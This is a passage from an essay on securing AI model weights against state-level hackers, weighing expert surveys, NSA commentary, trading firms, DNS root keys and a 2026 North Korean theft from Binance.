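RAND's treatment of evidence probably pushed the scores upward. RAND set aside an expert's score if known cases directly contradicted it, for example, if the expert said a group could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out several times. That is reasonable, but public evidence can seldom correct a score that overstates a group's ability, because it doesn't include failures that stayed secret.

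The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what would keep attackers out. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, including top-tier states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a priority operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which are central to the case that weights are easier to protect than other secrets. Some considered these limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, but others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

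Experts from government and the leading labs could not agree on whether a top-tier state can be stopped, and the public record contains far less information than they had, so it can't settle the question. The experts did broadly agree that insiders are a serious risk and that good basic infrastructure matters. A lab can start working on both without waiting for the disagreement to be resolved.

### Magical amulets and unread logs

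*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a column for a computing magazine, is a famous comic version of the fatalist view. Mickens wrote that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. Against everyone else, he says, a good password and common sense will probably be enough. Against the Mossad, he suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and he expects those to fail too.

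Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, was mocking security experts who study exotic attacks while ordinary people still can't think of a good password. His advice is sensible for someone with an email account but fits an AI lab badly, because a lab can hire guards, isolate its servers and pay people to watch them. He also treats an intelligence service as a single, unlimited threat. The same service might send one target a phishing email and spend years on another, and a lab's defenses could stop the first operation without stopping the second.

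In a 2016 talk, Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, described how its hackers broke into networks. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports that he thought people overrated zero-days. His hackers studied a network until they knew it better than its owners, then looked for passwords left in scripts, networks that weren't divided into sections, and log warnings that nobody had read. NSA teams that test other organizations' defenses sometimes returned two years later to find the problems from their last report unfixed.

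A company can fix all of these problems itself. According to Boing Boing's *Head of NSA's hacker squad explains how to armor networks* (2016), one of the NSA's nightmares is a separate device that records a network's traffic and a clever administrator who reads the records. Joyce, the head of the hacking unit, also recommended limiting who can access important systems and allowing only approved programs to run.

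But he did not say that such measures would keep the NSA out. According to eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers*, he told the audience that persistence and focus would get his hackers into any large network without a zero-day. His warning may apply less to model weights than to a lab's email, because a lab can keep its weights on a small network with few users and programs, which its staff have a much better chance of knowing thoroughly.

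Some security experts also questioned why the NSA would help people keep it out. Charlie Miller, a former NSA analyst quoted in eWeek, asked on Twitter whether anyone would trust their boss's boss on the subject. Schneier thought the advice was good, but that the NSA probably considered its own methods too sophisticated for it to matter much. If he was right, the advice would work better against less capable states. But the NSA also has a duty to protect American networks, and Joyce had been deputy head of the part that does so. His talk is good evidence that ordinary diligence makes a state's work harder, but weak evidence about whether a far more diligent defender could keep the state out.

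### Secrets that seem to have stayed secret

A convincing counterexample would be a company that a top-tier state tried hard but failed to break into, and that would have noticed a successful break-in.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares AI labs to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street. Employees can carry a trading firm's secrets out in their heads, as they can a lab's algorithmic secrets. A trading firm has a fair chance of noticing a leak, because its profits should fall when a rival copies its strategy.

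The trading firms do not always succeed in keeping their secrets. In April 2024, Jane Street sued a competitor and two former traders, accusing them of taking a secret strategy, and the parties later settled. There is also little sign that a top-tier state has ever made a trading firm its priority. The firms still show that a private company can keep most small secrets from rivals who would pay well for them, which is useful evidence for a lab whose employees get offers from competitors.

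The keys to the internet's naming system, which Wiblin and DasSarma discussed on 80,000 Hours, are better protected. Wiblin recalled from a video that a metal enclosure around the keys blocks radio signals, that six of nine keyholders must be present to open the vault, and that each knows only part of the password.

ICANN, a nonprofit, manages these keys, so they are an example of a very valuable secret that isn't guarded by a government. But a lab can't lock away a model that is serving customers. A state that wants to spy on internet traffic also has easier ways to do it, so it may never have tried very hard to get the keys.

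### The theft from Binance

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide a fairer test. They have enormous sums to protect, North Korea attacks them constantly, and a successful theft is hard to hide because the stolen money moves on public ledgers. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

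AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars) summarizes Binance's account. In June, a developer who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and move its digital money, downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the developer's credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

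In September, a different engineer who was looking for a new job had an online interview with someone posing as the head of a fake company, then downloaded code containing malware. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

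The company received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. It had to invent procedures to cancel the permissions the hackers had given themselves. The last theft came nearly four hours after the first.

Failed attacks are rarely counted, but AsiaOne also reports that Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was as serious as the attempt that succeeded, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98 percent. At that rate, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of 58 independent attempts would succeed. Many of the 57 were probably much less serious, so Binance's real record against determined attacks may have been worse.

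The June break-in shows that detection can achieve little against a persistent attacker. Binance caught the hackers and did what most companies would have done, but the hackers came back through someone else, with a better idea of whom to target. They had reason to be patient, because the prize was nearly eight times the highest estimate that RAND cites for North Korea's yearly spending on cyber operations.

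The Binance theft is therefore strong evidence that a company with billions of dollars at stake can still lose to a state, even to North Korea, which is usually considered less capable than China or the United States. It is weaker evidence that Binance could not have prevented the theft. Binance said that the theft should not have happened. Access to two developers' computers and credentials was enough to move billions, and the company had no procedure ready for shutting the hackers out. Like Microsoft's errors, these were weaknesses that a company could have corrected without a government's help.

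Stealing money is also easier than stealing weights in that a short instruction can transfer billions of dollars. To copy a two-terabyte model in four minutes, the hackers would have needed a connection of about 67 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, they could have copied about 90 percent of it in four hours. A lab that had no egress limit and took as long as Binance to shut out an intruder could lose that much of its model after the alarm went off.

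A lab would find it much harder to recover from a theft, because nobody can freeze a copied model the way they can freeze stolen money. Binance and others froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, and the company said it would repay its customers.

### AI that finds flaws

In 2022, Wiblin asked DasSarma on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether AI that was good at finding flaws would help attackers more than defenders. DasSarma thought such AI would probably improve security, because researchers could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. AI might also help programmers prove that their software behaves as intended, and help defenders inspect network traffic for stolen data.

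Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it. Suppose a lab's software has 100 serious flaws, and the lab and a state each have an AI system that finds 90 percent of them. If the lab looks first and fixes everything it finds, 10 flaws remain. The state finds about 9 of those if the two systems miss flaws independently, and none if they miss the same ones. But if the lab fixes only half of what it finds, 55 flaws remain, and the state finds about 50. The speed of repairs can therefore matter more than the quality of the AI.

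Joyce's stories of organizations that hadn't fixed known problems after two years suggest that repairs will often be too slow. AI can write many of the fixes, but someone still has to test them, interrupt services to install them, and wait for suppliers to update their products. Labs also have an advantage because they can use their best models on their own defenses before releasing those models to anyone else.

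AI also reduces the effort each attempt takes. If it lets a state make 200 attempts instead of 20, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the state's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 18 percent to 87 percent. The defender would have to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent to bring the overall chance back to 18 percent.

The evidence from 2026 that AI helps attackers is clearer than the evidence that it helps defenders. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems within days of starting, and Calif's small team used AI to help get past a protection that Apple had spent five years on. At Binance, the hackers are known to have misused an AI tool that the company had installed for its own staff. The laundering was also highly automated, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but an investigator quoted by Greig thought that people were probably supervising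 an ordinary program, not an AI agent.

Binance also had extensive AI defenses. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) credits more than 100 AI models with helping the company stop 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. But those systems protected customers from fraud, and five months after the page appeared, hackers robbed the company through its engineers.

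Finding every flaw in Binance's code would not have stopped an engineer from going to a fake job interview. AI might have been more useful afterward, by noticing that the engineer's computer was suddenly taking control of wallet developers' machines. The hackers had that access for nine days before they took any money. Binance now says it is spending more on AI that detects intruders.
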